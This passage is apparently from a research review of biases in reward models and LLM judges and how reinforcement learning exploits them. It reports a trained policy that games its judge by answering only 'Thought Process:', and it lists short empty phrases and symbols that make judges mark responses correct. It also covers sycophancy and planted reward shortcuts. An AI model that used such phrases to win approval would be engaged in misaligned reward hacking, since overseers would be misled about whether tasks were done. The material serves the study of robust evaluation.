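$P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It compares whole distributions, so it can detect differences between distributions with the same average.

Wang and colleagues describe independence as necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Even its necessity depends on their causal diagram. Suppose careful writers produce answers that are both longer and more accurate. A grader that checks only accuracy is invariant, because padding never changes its scores, but those scores still correlate with length. The penalty would push this grader away from the right behaviour.

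In their clearest test, they trained reward models on questions where the user tentatively suggests the correct answer, and added "Yes, you are right." to the start of 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. A policy trained with the ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7% of test prompts. This fell to 62.6% with the penalty and to 19.8% with a version that applied the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses. Because the user was right in these prompts, the experiment measures reliance on the phrase and doesn't test whether the policy would endorse mistakes.

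*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* describes a method called DIR, which applies the same idea to pairs of responses. Let $P$ be the reward model's predicted preference and $b$ a label for which response is longer. The goal is to maximize

$$I(P;\,x,y_1,y_2) - \lambda\, I(P;\,b).$$

The Bradley–Terry loss already provides a lower bound on the first term. For the second, the researchers train a small classifier $q$ to guess $b$ from $\Delta h$, the difference between the network's internal vectors for the two responses. They then penalize the reward model by

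$$\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid\Delta h_i) - \frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j\mid\Delta h_i)\Big],$$

where $B$ is the number of pairs in the batch. The penalty is zero if the classifier finds no trace of length in the vectors. It is an upper bound on the information only if the classifier is accurate, so a weak classifier could miss what remains. Unlike ODIN's penalty, this one compares responses to the same prompt, so a prompt offset can't satisfy it.

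A method can succeed even if it only slightly reduces the raw correlation between score and length. DIR reduced that correlation on the benchmark RM-Bench only from 0.53 to 0.47, but reinforcement learning with DIR raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on nine benchmarks from 62.8 to 66.2, compared with 63.3 for a widely used open reward model. Llama's average response length on Arena-Hard also fell from 754 to 679 tokens.

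### Biases that persisted in 2026

Fein and colleagues tested the four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. Three of the recent models belong to the Skywork V2 family, and the fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows the results for length, hedging and agreement with the user.

| Reward model | Correct solution beats wrong one, original length | Same, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Agrees with a user's wrong answer |
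|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Allen AI Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |

DeBERTa has the usual bias toward longer responses. It couldn't tell correct solutions from wrong ones at their original length, but usually picked the correct solution once that solution was padded. The recent models are biased against length, perhaps because their developers chose training data to discourage verbosity. But the padded solution, unlike the other two, is a rewrite, and the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote it may have introduced errors. Such errors could justify part of the drop in the recent models' scores.

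The hedging test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer. A correct answer can reasonably lose some reward for hedging, but the reward models often scored a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. When both answers were wrong, the hedged one should have scored higher, but on school mathematics the Skywork Llama model scored it higher only 0.7% of the time.

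To test for agreement with the user, often called sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own. They then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The last column shows how often the model switched to the suggested answer.

The order of the options also affected accuracy. When the question listed the options, the Skywork Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, and DeBERTa's differed by 37 points. The recent models tended to favor the first option, while DeBERTa tended to favor the last.

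The final bias is towards the style of particular language models. Style can reveal who wrote a text, as the word-frequency classifier on EmoPrefer showed. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Like raw correlations with length, these may partly reflect quality, because responses that resemble a stronger model's writing may be better.

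### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues' correction needs no retraining. They take the network's final internal vectors for two sets of responses, such as padded and original solutions, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction $p$ that represents padding. They then remove that direction from the vector $h$ of every new response:

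$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

With a linear head $w$, the correction subtracts $\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p)$ from the score. It therefore acts like a penalty or bonus for padding, based on the network's representation of the response rather than a word count. It assumes that one direction captures most of the bias.

| Reward model | Padded correct solution beats wrong one, before and after | Accuracy lost to hedging, before and after |
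|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 points |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 points |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 points |
| Allen AI Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 points |
| DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 points |

Accuracy on unpadded solutions barely changed for the recent models. In best-of-64 selection on school mathematics, the average correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt shrank in size from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The raw correlation on RewardBench 2 would have been misleading here too. It rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen AI model because the correction removed a penalty on long answers.

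A direct answer is better than a hedged one when it is correct, but the hedging correction weakened the Skywork Llama model's preference for it. On school mathematics questions the model could answer, it preferred the direct correct answer every time before the correction and 59.9% of the time afterwards. A related correction for stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high") raised the correlation between one model's preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but at the same strength it lowered the correlation for the Skywork Llama model from 0.35 to 0.13.

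Results for answer order were mixed, and the method failed on sycophancy. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it reduced the rate at which the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model adopted wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But the rate at which correct suggestions fixed its mistakes also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The model apparently became less responsive to the user in general. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement and useful information lie along the same direction inside these models. They don't expect any single direction to remove the style bias either.

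Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction, and to the same level with the length, order and hedging corrections combined. The researchers call this no worse than the original, but their test allowed a drop of up to 5 points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. Even a successful correction may lead a policy to exploit a different bias, an effect known as reward bias substitution.

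### Changing the emphasis and keeping the text

LLM judges take instructions, so an evaluator can also keep the response the same and ask the judge to weigh the response's qualities differently. In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) had GPT-5.6 score a one-line summary of a news article, and it gave a 6 out of 10. It gave a 5 when told to put more weight on how much of the article the summary covered, and a 7 when told to put less weight on coverage.

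PRISM uses such shifts to correct the judge. For each attribute $k$, let $s^0$ be the ordinary score and $s_k^{+}$ and $s_k^{-}$ the scores with more and less emphasis. The corrected score is

$$\hat y = s^0 - \sum_k\Big[\beta_k^{+}\,(s_k^{+} - s^0) + \beta_k^{-}\,(s^0 - s_k^{-})\Big].$$

Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, finds the $\beta$ values that bring the corrected scores closest to human ratings. Grading a new response then requires the extra scores but no human rating.

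On news summaries, the correction raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.71 for Jev, a model built for scoring, and from 0.69 to 0.71 for GPT-5.6. The gains on short stories were larger, from 0.46 to 0.60 for Jev and from 0.46 to 0.55 for GPT-5.6. Methods that score each criterion in a rubric separately still did better in three of these four cases. On four other benchmarks, Jev's gains were at most 1.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

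Yamamoto and Kuroki warn that the coefficients don't identify the judge's internal weights, so a large coefficient for length can't be read as the amount by which the judge overvalues length. One reason is that nobody knows how far an instruction moves those weights. If "weigh length more heavily" changes the weight by an unknown amount $u$, and the score changes by $g$ per unit of weight, the observed shift is $ug$. The correction depends on the product $\beta u g$, where $\beta$ is the coefficient, so a coefficient of 2 with a weak instruction fits the data exactly as well as a coefficient of 1 with an instruction twice as strong.

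Mentioning an attribute also affects the score. Asking Jev to weigh an attribute "exactly as heavily as you normally would" moved its scores 1.2 to 3.1 times as much as neutral remarks did. The attributes also overlap. Eight instructions about quality, such as accuracy and coherence, gave a correlation of 0.705, eight about style gave 0.710, and all sixteen gave 0.711. Very different sets of coefficients can therefore produce almost the same correction. This means that a correction that works through length doesn't show that length was the judge's problem.

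### When detail is part of the quality

The main objection to all these corrections is that some responses are longer because they say more, like the medical answer that included a warning. A grader that ignores everything associated with length therefore also ignores some content.

In ODIN's data, people preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs. A grader whose choices were independent of length would pick the longer one half the time, so it would have to disagree with people on at least 16% of pairs. The preference data don't show whether this disagreement would be an improvement, because people were biased toward long answers, or a loss, because the longer answers had useful detail.

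In some experiments, reducing a bias also reduced accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained reward models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a topic such as music or acting. The stronger version of their penalty for the resulting bias cut its average size from 18 to 6 points, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic fell from 74% to 58%. The milder version left a bias of 12 points and raised accuracy to 88%. On restaurant reviews, however, the stronger version reduced the bias and raised accuracy from 70% to 99%, so removing a feature doesn't always remove useful information.

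Length-controlled win rates also leave it unclear whether a judge is responding to content or length. GPT-4 Turbo's controlled rate was still 8 points lower when the model had to be concise, which could be leftover length bias or a fair penalty for missing detail. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that varying the requested length moved another model's controlled rate between 23% and 29%. It argues that many requests have no clear right length, and proposes stating a length in the instruction so that the judge can check whether the response meets it.

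The objection is much weaker for features that can change without affecting what a response says, such as putting the whole response in bold. In the DIR experiments, an ordinary reward model trained on data with a small number of misleading examples added preferred the bold version of a response 89.0% of the time. With DIR, this fell to 51.2%. Accuracy rose on three of RewardBench's four subsets but fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on the other.

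Fein and colleagues don't aim for full independence from length. They allow scores to be related to length overall, but length should make no difference between equally correct answers, so that padding alone never makes a wrong answer win. This lets a reward model favor longer answers where they are more often correct, but it requires questions with verifiable answers. For an explanation or a letter, an evaluator first has to decide which details the reader needs, and can then compare a version that adds one of those details with a version that adds the same number of filler words.

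## Responses with no content that earn high marks

An evaluator can test a grader with a response that has no content, such as a blank space or the single word "Solution". Such a response doesn't answer any question, so the evaluator knows the right verdict without asking human raters. The evaluator also doesn't have to decide which words are filler, which is often unclear in a letter. If the grader accepts the response as correct, its verdict must have come from something other than an answer, perhaps the question, the reference answer or a general tendency to approve.

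The false positive rate is the share of wrong or empty responses that the grader marks as correct. Every such acceptance is an error, which makes the rate easier to interpret than the result of a deletion test. In a deletion test, a grader can still agree with human ratings without the response, because some prompts get better answers than others. A low false positive rate is less informative than a high one, because a grader that rejected every response would have a rate of 0%.

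### A constant output at the top of the rankings

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reported an early version of this test. It used a "null model", a program that gives the same irrelevant response to every instruction. The null model had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, so correcting for length did not prevent a high score. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, results that would have put it among the top models of the time.

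The constant text was an attack on the judge, so these scores don't show how often a judge would accept a harmless blank response. AlpacaEval's judge also has no verified answer to compare with the response. A reference answer should make such mistakes much less likely, because the judge then only has to decide whether two answers match.

### Ten empty responses and a reference answer

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges that were given a reference answer. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checker compares each response with a known answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Developers use an LLM judge as the checker when correct answers can take too many forms for a program to recognize. The judge receives the question, the response and the reference, and outputs YES or NO. General-purpose judges were instructed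 to compare only the final answers, and to output NO if the response was unclear or incomplete.

The researchers submitted ten responses that contained no answer. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were openings with nothing after them: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

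The more than 18,000 questions came from five datasets. Three were mathematical: GSM8K, the harder MATH, and AIME, which has problems from an American competition. The other two were a mixed-subject set and NaturalReasoning, a set of open questions from many fields. The table gives each judge's average false positive rate over the ten responses, and its highest rate for a single response on a single dataset.

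| Judge | Mixed subjects | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 83.0% | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
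| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6% | 16.1% | 8.5% | 23.4% | 3.7% | 54.1% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

The last three judges are models that developers had trained specifically to check answers.

On the mixed-subject set, the averages ranged from 66% for Llama 3 70B to under 1% for o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 10%. But Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems, and o1 accepted the promise to solve the problem step by step on 37.3% of GSM8K problems. An evaluator who tested only the mixed-subject set would have missed both failures.

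Acceptance rates depend as much on the response as on the dataset. On AIME, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of problems and "Solution" on 0.1%. An opening can also remain effective after small changes in wording. The researchers searched about 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the three English openings and tested GPT-4o with six of those phrases. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." on 50.0% of GSM8K problems and "mental process" on 16.1%.

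A judge's agreement with human experts on real responses gave little indication of whether it would accept empty ones. On 500 real responses, Qwen2.5 72B's verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 with those of human experts. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. Qwen2.5 7B had a lower kappa, 0.80, but accepted far fewer empty responses. Real responses usually contain an attempt at an answer, so agreement on them reveals little about how a judge treats responses without one.

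### The training run that exposed the flaw

Zhao and colleagues found the problem when a training run failed. They were training a Qwen2.5 7B policy on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply even though the training objective penalized it.

The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. For 94.3% of them, its entire response was "Thought Process:", and nearly all the other responses were similar openings. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs as correct, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have thought the model was very successful.

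A policy can earn more reward by writing only an opening, instead of attempting the question, whenever the judge accepts openings more often than the policy's real attempts. If the judge approves 60% of the attempts and 90% of the openings, switching to openings raises the average reward from 0.6 to 0.9.

### Does the judge solve the question itself?

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes solved the question itself and compared its own solution with the reference, although it had been told to compare the response with the reference. A judge that does this will accept an empty response whenever its own solution matches the reference. They suggest that large models do this more often than mid-sized ones, which would explain why some large judges accept more empty responses.

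The idea leads to a simple prediction. Suppose the judge can solve a share $p$ of the questions and substitutes its own solution for the response a share $q$ of the time. If the two are independent and the judge makes no other mistakes,

$$\text{false positive rate} = q\,p \le p.$$

The rate should therefore be lower on harder questions, and it can never exceed the judge's own accuracy.

Across seven Qwen2.5 models, the false positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The researchers propose that the smallest model compares the texts literally, the next two accept loose similarity, the middle two compare carefully, and the largest two solve the question themselves. The evidence for this explanation is weak, since it needs four behaviours to account for seven models. The two Llama 3 judges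 also had similar overall rates, 76.9% at 8 billion parameters and 80.6% at 70 billion. A low false positive rate isn't enough to make a model a good judge, since the 0.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts had a kappa of only 0.10 with human verdicts.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning first, is a better test. The researchers had four judges reason about each response five times and took the majority verdict. The table gives the average false positive rates before and after this change.

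| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |

When they reasoned in writing, all four judges accepted empty responses most often on GSM8K, less often on MATH and least often on AIME. This fits the prediction, since GSM8K is the easiest of the three and AIME the hardest. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on MATH as 75.5%, which allows a rough check on the numbers. Under the formula, the model would have used its own solution on about 68% of MATH problems when it reasoned in writing, and on about 29% when it didn't. The 29% figure is probably too low, because a model solves fewer problems when it must answer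 YES or NO immediately.

The explanation fails for the Llama judges when they don't write out their reasoning. Llama 3 8B accepted empty responses on 82.0% of AIME problems, far more than a model of its size could solve. Something else must have led it to approve them, and that effect mostly disappeared when it wrote out its reasoning. The explanation doesn't fit Claude 4 Sonnet well either, although that model's behaviour suggested it. Claude accepted empty responses on 4.7% of GSM8K problems and 28.2% of the much harder AIME problems. It may have compared answers directly on easy problems and solved only the hard ones, but that is a guess.

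Reasoning and voting are also unreliable defences. On the two general datasets, they lowered the error rates of three judges but raised Qwen2.5 7B's, from 9.0% to 34.6% on the mixed-subject set. Voting can't correct an error that the judge makes in most of its five attempts.

### Taking away the question

A judge can't solve a question it hasn't received. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, leaving only the response and the reference, Qwen2.5 72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME. They recommend leaving the question out when grading mathematics but advise caution on general topics, where a judge may need it to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

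These drops support the explanation but don't prove it. Removing the question also leaves the judge with the much simpler task of comparing two short texts, which may reduce errors of every kind. On NaturalReasoning, the same judge accepted 62.3% of empty responses with the question and still accepted 50.1% without it, so most of its errors there can't have come from solving the question.

A later experiment suggests that the prompt's wording matters at least as much. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on 471 mathematics problems with a different prompt that also left out the question. The judge accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of them. The same model accepted that phrase on 12.1% of MATH problems when given Zhao and colleagues' earlier prompt without the question. The problems also differ, but self-solving can't explain either figure because the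 judge never saw the questions.

Some related experiments support the broader idea that a judge's own answer can interfere with its grading. Kumar and colleagues predicted that removing the question would lower a judge's balanced accuracy by at least 0.10, but accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790. This could happen if the judge had been grading against its own wrong answer when it could see the question.

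Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade against the reference they were given. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random answer of the same type. Judges often rejected responses that matched the new reference. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference was the answer the judge would have given, so it came from a conflict between the reference and the judge's own answer, not from an inability to compare. Asking GPT-4o to reason before grading increased the drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points.

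Newer judges seem to follow the reference more closely. GPT-5's accuracy in the same SciQ test fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), judges including GPT-5.2 often gave correct student answers almost no marks when given deliberately false official solutions to physics questions. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that extra reasoning effort hardly changed a judge's marks when the judge had the official answer, but mattered when it didn't. If the judges had been solving the questions themselves, extra effort should have mattered in both cases.

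Lee and colleagues' method also suggests testing the explanation directly by grading empty responses against wrong references. A judge that compares the reference with its own correct solution would find a mismatch and reject the response, while one that tends to approve would keep accepting it.

### Training on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues repaired the flaw by adding examples of it to a judge's training data. They started with an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, each with a question and a reference. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution and kept only the first sentence, which typically restates the problem and gives a plan but no answer. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO and trained two models, called Master-RMs, on the combined data.

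None of the ten test responses appeared in the added examples, but the 7-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted them only 0.1% of the time on average. Its highest acceptance rate was 2.9%, on NaturalReasoning when the response was a colon. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 0.8%, with a maximum of 5.4%.

The added sentences account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same 160,000 responses, without the added sentences.

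| Model | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | Kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% | 80.2% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% | 0.90 |

Most of the drop in the average came with ordinary training in checking answers, though the two trained models also used a slightly different prompt. The truncated sentences mainly reduced the worst remaining cases.

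Training on so many extra rejections could have made the judge reject too many correct answers. The comparison with Multi-sub RM shows little sign of this. Accuracy fell by about half a point on VerifyBench, a human-annotated test of judges that are given reference answers, and rose by about two points on its harder version. The difference in kappa is too small to be meaningful in a sample of 500.

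The repair covers openings like those the researchers added. They note that phrases from the end of a solution, such as a statement that the answer has been checked, might also mislead a judge, but leave those to future work. A judge that rejects every empty phrase could still accept a wrong answer that looks plausible.

### Rates on judges tested in 2026

Lyu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on newer judges. They tested 14 short texts that contained no worked answer, ranging from single symbols to unsupported claims of correctness, on the same 471 problems. The table gives the rates for two of the texts.

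| Judge | A lone opening brace | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier 1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| xVerify 0.5B | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.0% | 1.5% |

The last two models, both from 2026, received the same prompt, without the question. Qwen3.8 27B accepted each of the 14 texts on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6 35B was nearly as strict with the other texts but accepted a single brace on 84.7% of problems. The cause is unknown. Both models would have passed a test that used only "Thought process:".

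Training a judge to be more accurate doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the DeepSeek model in the table to check mathematical answers. The resulting model, R1-Distill-Verifier, was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepted the brace almost five times as often. They also found that verifiers that write out their reasoning were easy to fool with empty symbols and gibberish, while those that output only a verdict, like xVerify, were much more robust.

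These figures come from open models small enough to run beside a training job on one graphics processor, so they don't show how the strongest closed judges would do. Other recent checks are narrower. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a judge based on OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model rejected 97 of 100 empty answers. The three it accepted were its only errors in the set of constructed test cases.

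Some developers no longer send blank responses to the judge. The same study marks empty answers wrong by rule, as does *SleuthBench* (2026), a benchmark of data analysis. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, uses empty submissions to test its checkers before release, and the checkers rejected all 21. A rule for blanks takes little compute and catches every blank, but a response that contains only the word "Solution" still reaches the judge.

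Empty wording may now mislead AI judges less than wording that sounds relevant. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on answers to questions about images. Adding an explanation with no specific content made the judges slightly stricter on average, while a plausible justification for the particular answer cut their average rejection rate for wrong answers from 42.4% to 29.7%.

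A fixed list of phrases also misses anything its designers didn't think of. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifiers, reports a result from researchers who searched a judge's own output probabilities for tokens likely to win approval. The tokens they found pushed the false positive rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi treat this as an upper bound, because more realistic additions produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

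## What models learn when a grader trains them

Reinforcement learning passes some of a grader's faults on to the policy but not others. Zhao and colleagues' judge approved openings that contained no answer, and their policy ended up writing little except such openings. If the judge's scores had depended only on the question, the policy would have learned nothing from them. The formula that updates the policy explains this difference.

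### Which parts of a score reach the policy

The policy gradient is the direction in which an algorithm moves the policy's weights $\theta$ to raise its average score. For a prompt $x$, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Each sampled response moves the weights towards making that response more likely, in proportion to its score. Suppose part of the score, $c(x)$, depends only on the prompt. Its contribution is

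$$c(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = c(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = c(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so no update can raise them all at once. A pure prompt prior therefore teaches the policy nothing, and neither does the offset that Bradley–Terry training leaves arbitrary.

A bonus for a surface feature doesn't cancel, because it differs between responses to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that training with a KL penalty would reach if it ran to the optimum:

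$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big).$$

A bonus of $b$ points for bulleted responses multiplies their odds by $e^{b/\lambda}$. With $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4. A policy that used bullet points in 10% of its responses would then use them in 45%, even if readers didn't care about them.

### How GRPO enlarges small differences

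The prompt term cancels only on average. In a small sample it adds noise, so most algorithms subtract an estimate of the prompt's average score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gets this estimate from a group of responses to the same prompt. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), GRPO and its variants are now a standard part of training, with rewards from programs, LLM judges or reward models. The algorithm replaces each score with an advantage:

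$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four responses score 4.00, 4.01, 4.00 and 4.01. Their mean is 4.005 and their standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. Scores of 1, 9, 1 and 9 would give the same advantages. (With the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$, both groups get ±0.87.) Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator, but a constant of 0.0001 would only reduce the advantages in the first group to ±0.98.

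What the policy learns depends on the source of that 0.01. If it is random noise, the updates point in different directions and mostly cancel out over many prompts. If it comes from length, the updates all point the same way, and the policy learns to write longer responses as quickly as it would if length were worth 8 points.

Leaving out the division keeps small differences small. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tried this with a Bradley–Terry style reward and got better win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and more varied responses. The division had little effect when the reward was sparse and noise-free. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where nearly equal scores produced what it calls an "illusory advantage" and led to reward hacking. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026)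 explains that a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Without the division, a grader that barely distinguishes the policy's responses trains it slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance, the variance of the scores among the policy's own responses to one prompt. Let $V$ be its average over the training prompts at the start. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

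$$V^{-1/3}.$$

If $V$ falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises tenfold. The result also applies to progress on the true reward, and it holds no matter how accurate the reward model is. For example, a reward model that scores three responses 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 can rank them perfectly and still give the policy very little to learn from.

This gives a prompt prior an indirect drawback. If a developer rescales a grader's scores to an overall variance of 1, the average reward variance within a prompt is 1 minus the share of variance that lies between prompts. A grader with a between-prompt share of 74% on the policy's responses would have an average reward variance of 0.26.

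To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models, using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. One reward model ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did, so it was perfectly accurate, but its scores were compressed, with a reward variance of 0.11. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's response pairs correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The compressed model, which was built to combine high accuracy with low variance, helps explain the negative correlation. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

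High variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment, a public reward model with the highest variance for every starting policy produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in the true reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which would remove the compressed model's disadvantage. This would be safe for that model because it ranks responses perfectly, but with an ordinary grader the division also amplifies errors.

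### Shortcuts planted in a judge

Developers usually know neither the true quality of a response nor all of a judge's biases, so they can't easily tell when reward hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a known bias. Their reward was

$$r(x,y) = J(x,y) + 0.5\,b(y).$$

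The clean score $J$ came from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge that applied a rubric, a list of written criteria for each prompt. The bonus $b$ was 1 if a second judge found the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout.

The researchers trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the layout on HealthBench. The researchers suspect the policy rarely produced these features by chance.

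In GRPO, the bonus has no effect in a group where no response has the feature. If one response in a thousand has it, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain an example. When a group does contain one and its clean scores are tied, the response with the feature gets an advantage of about 2.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that this advantage is the same however small the bonus is, provided nothing is added to the denominator in the advantage formula. A shortcut can therefore stay hidden for hundreds of steps and then spread quickly.

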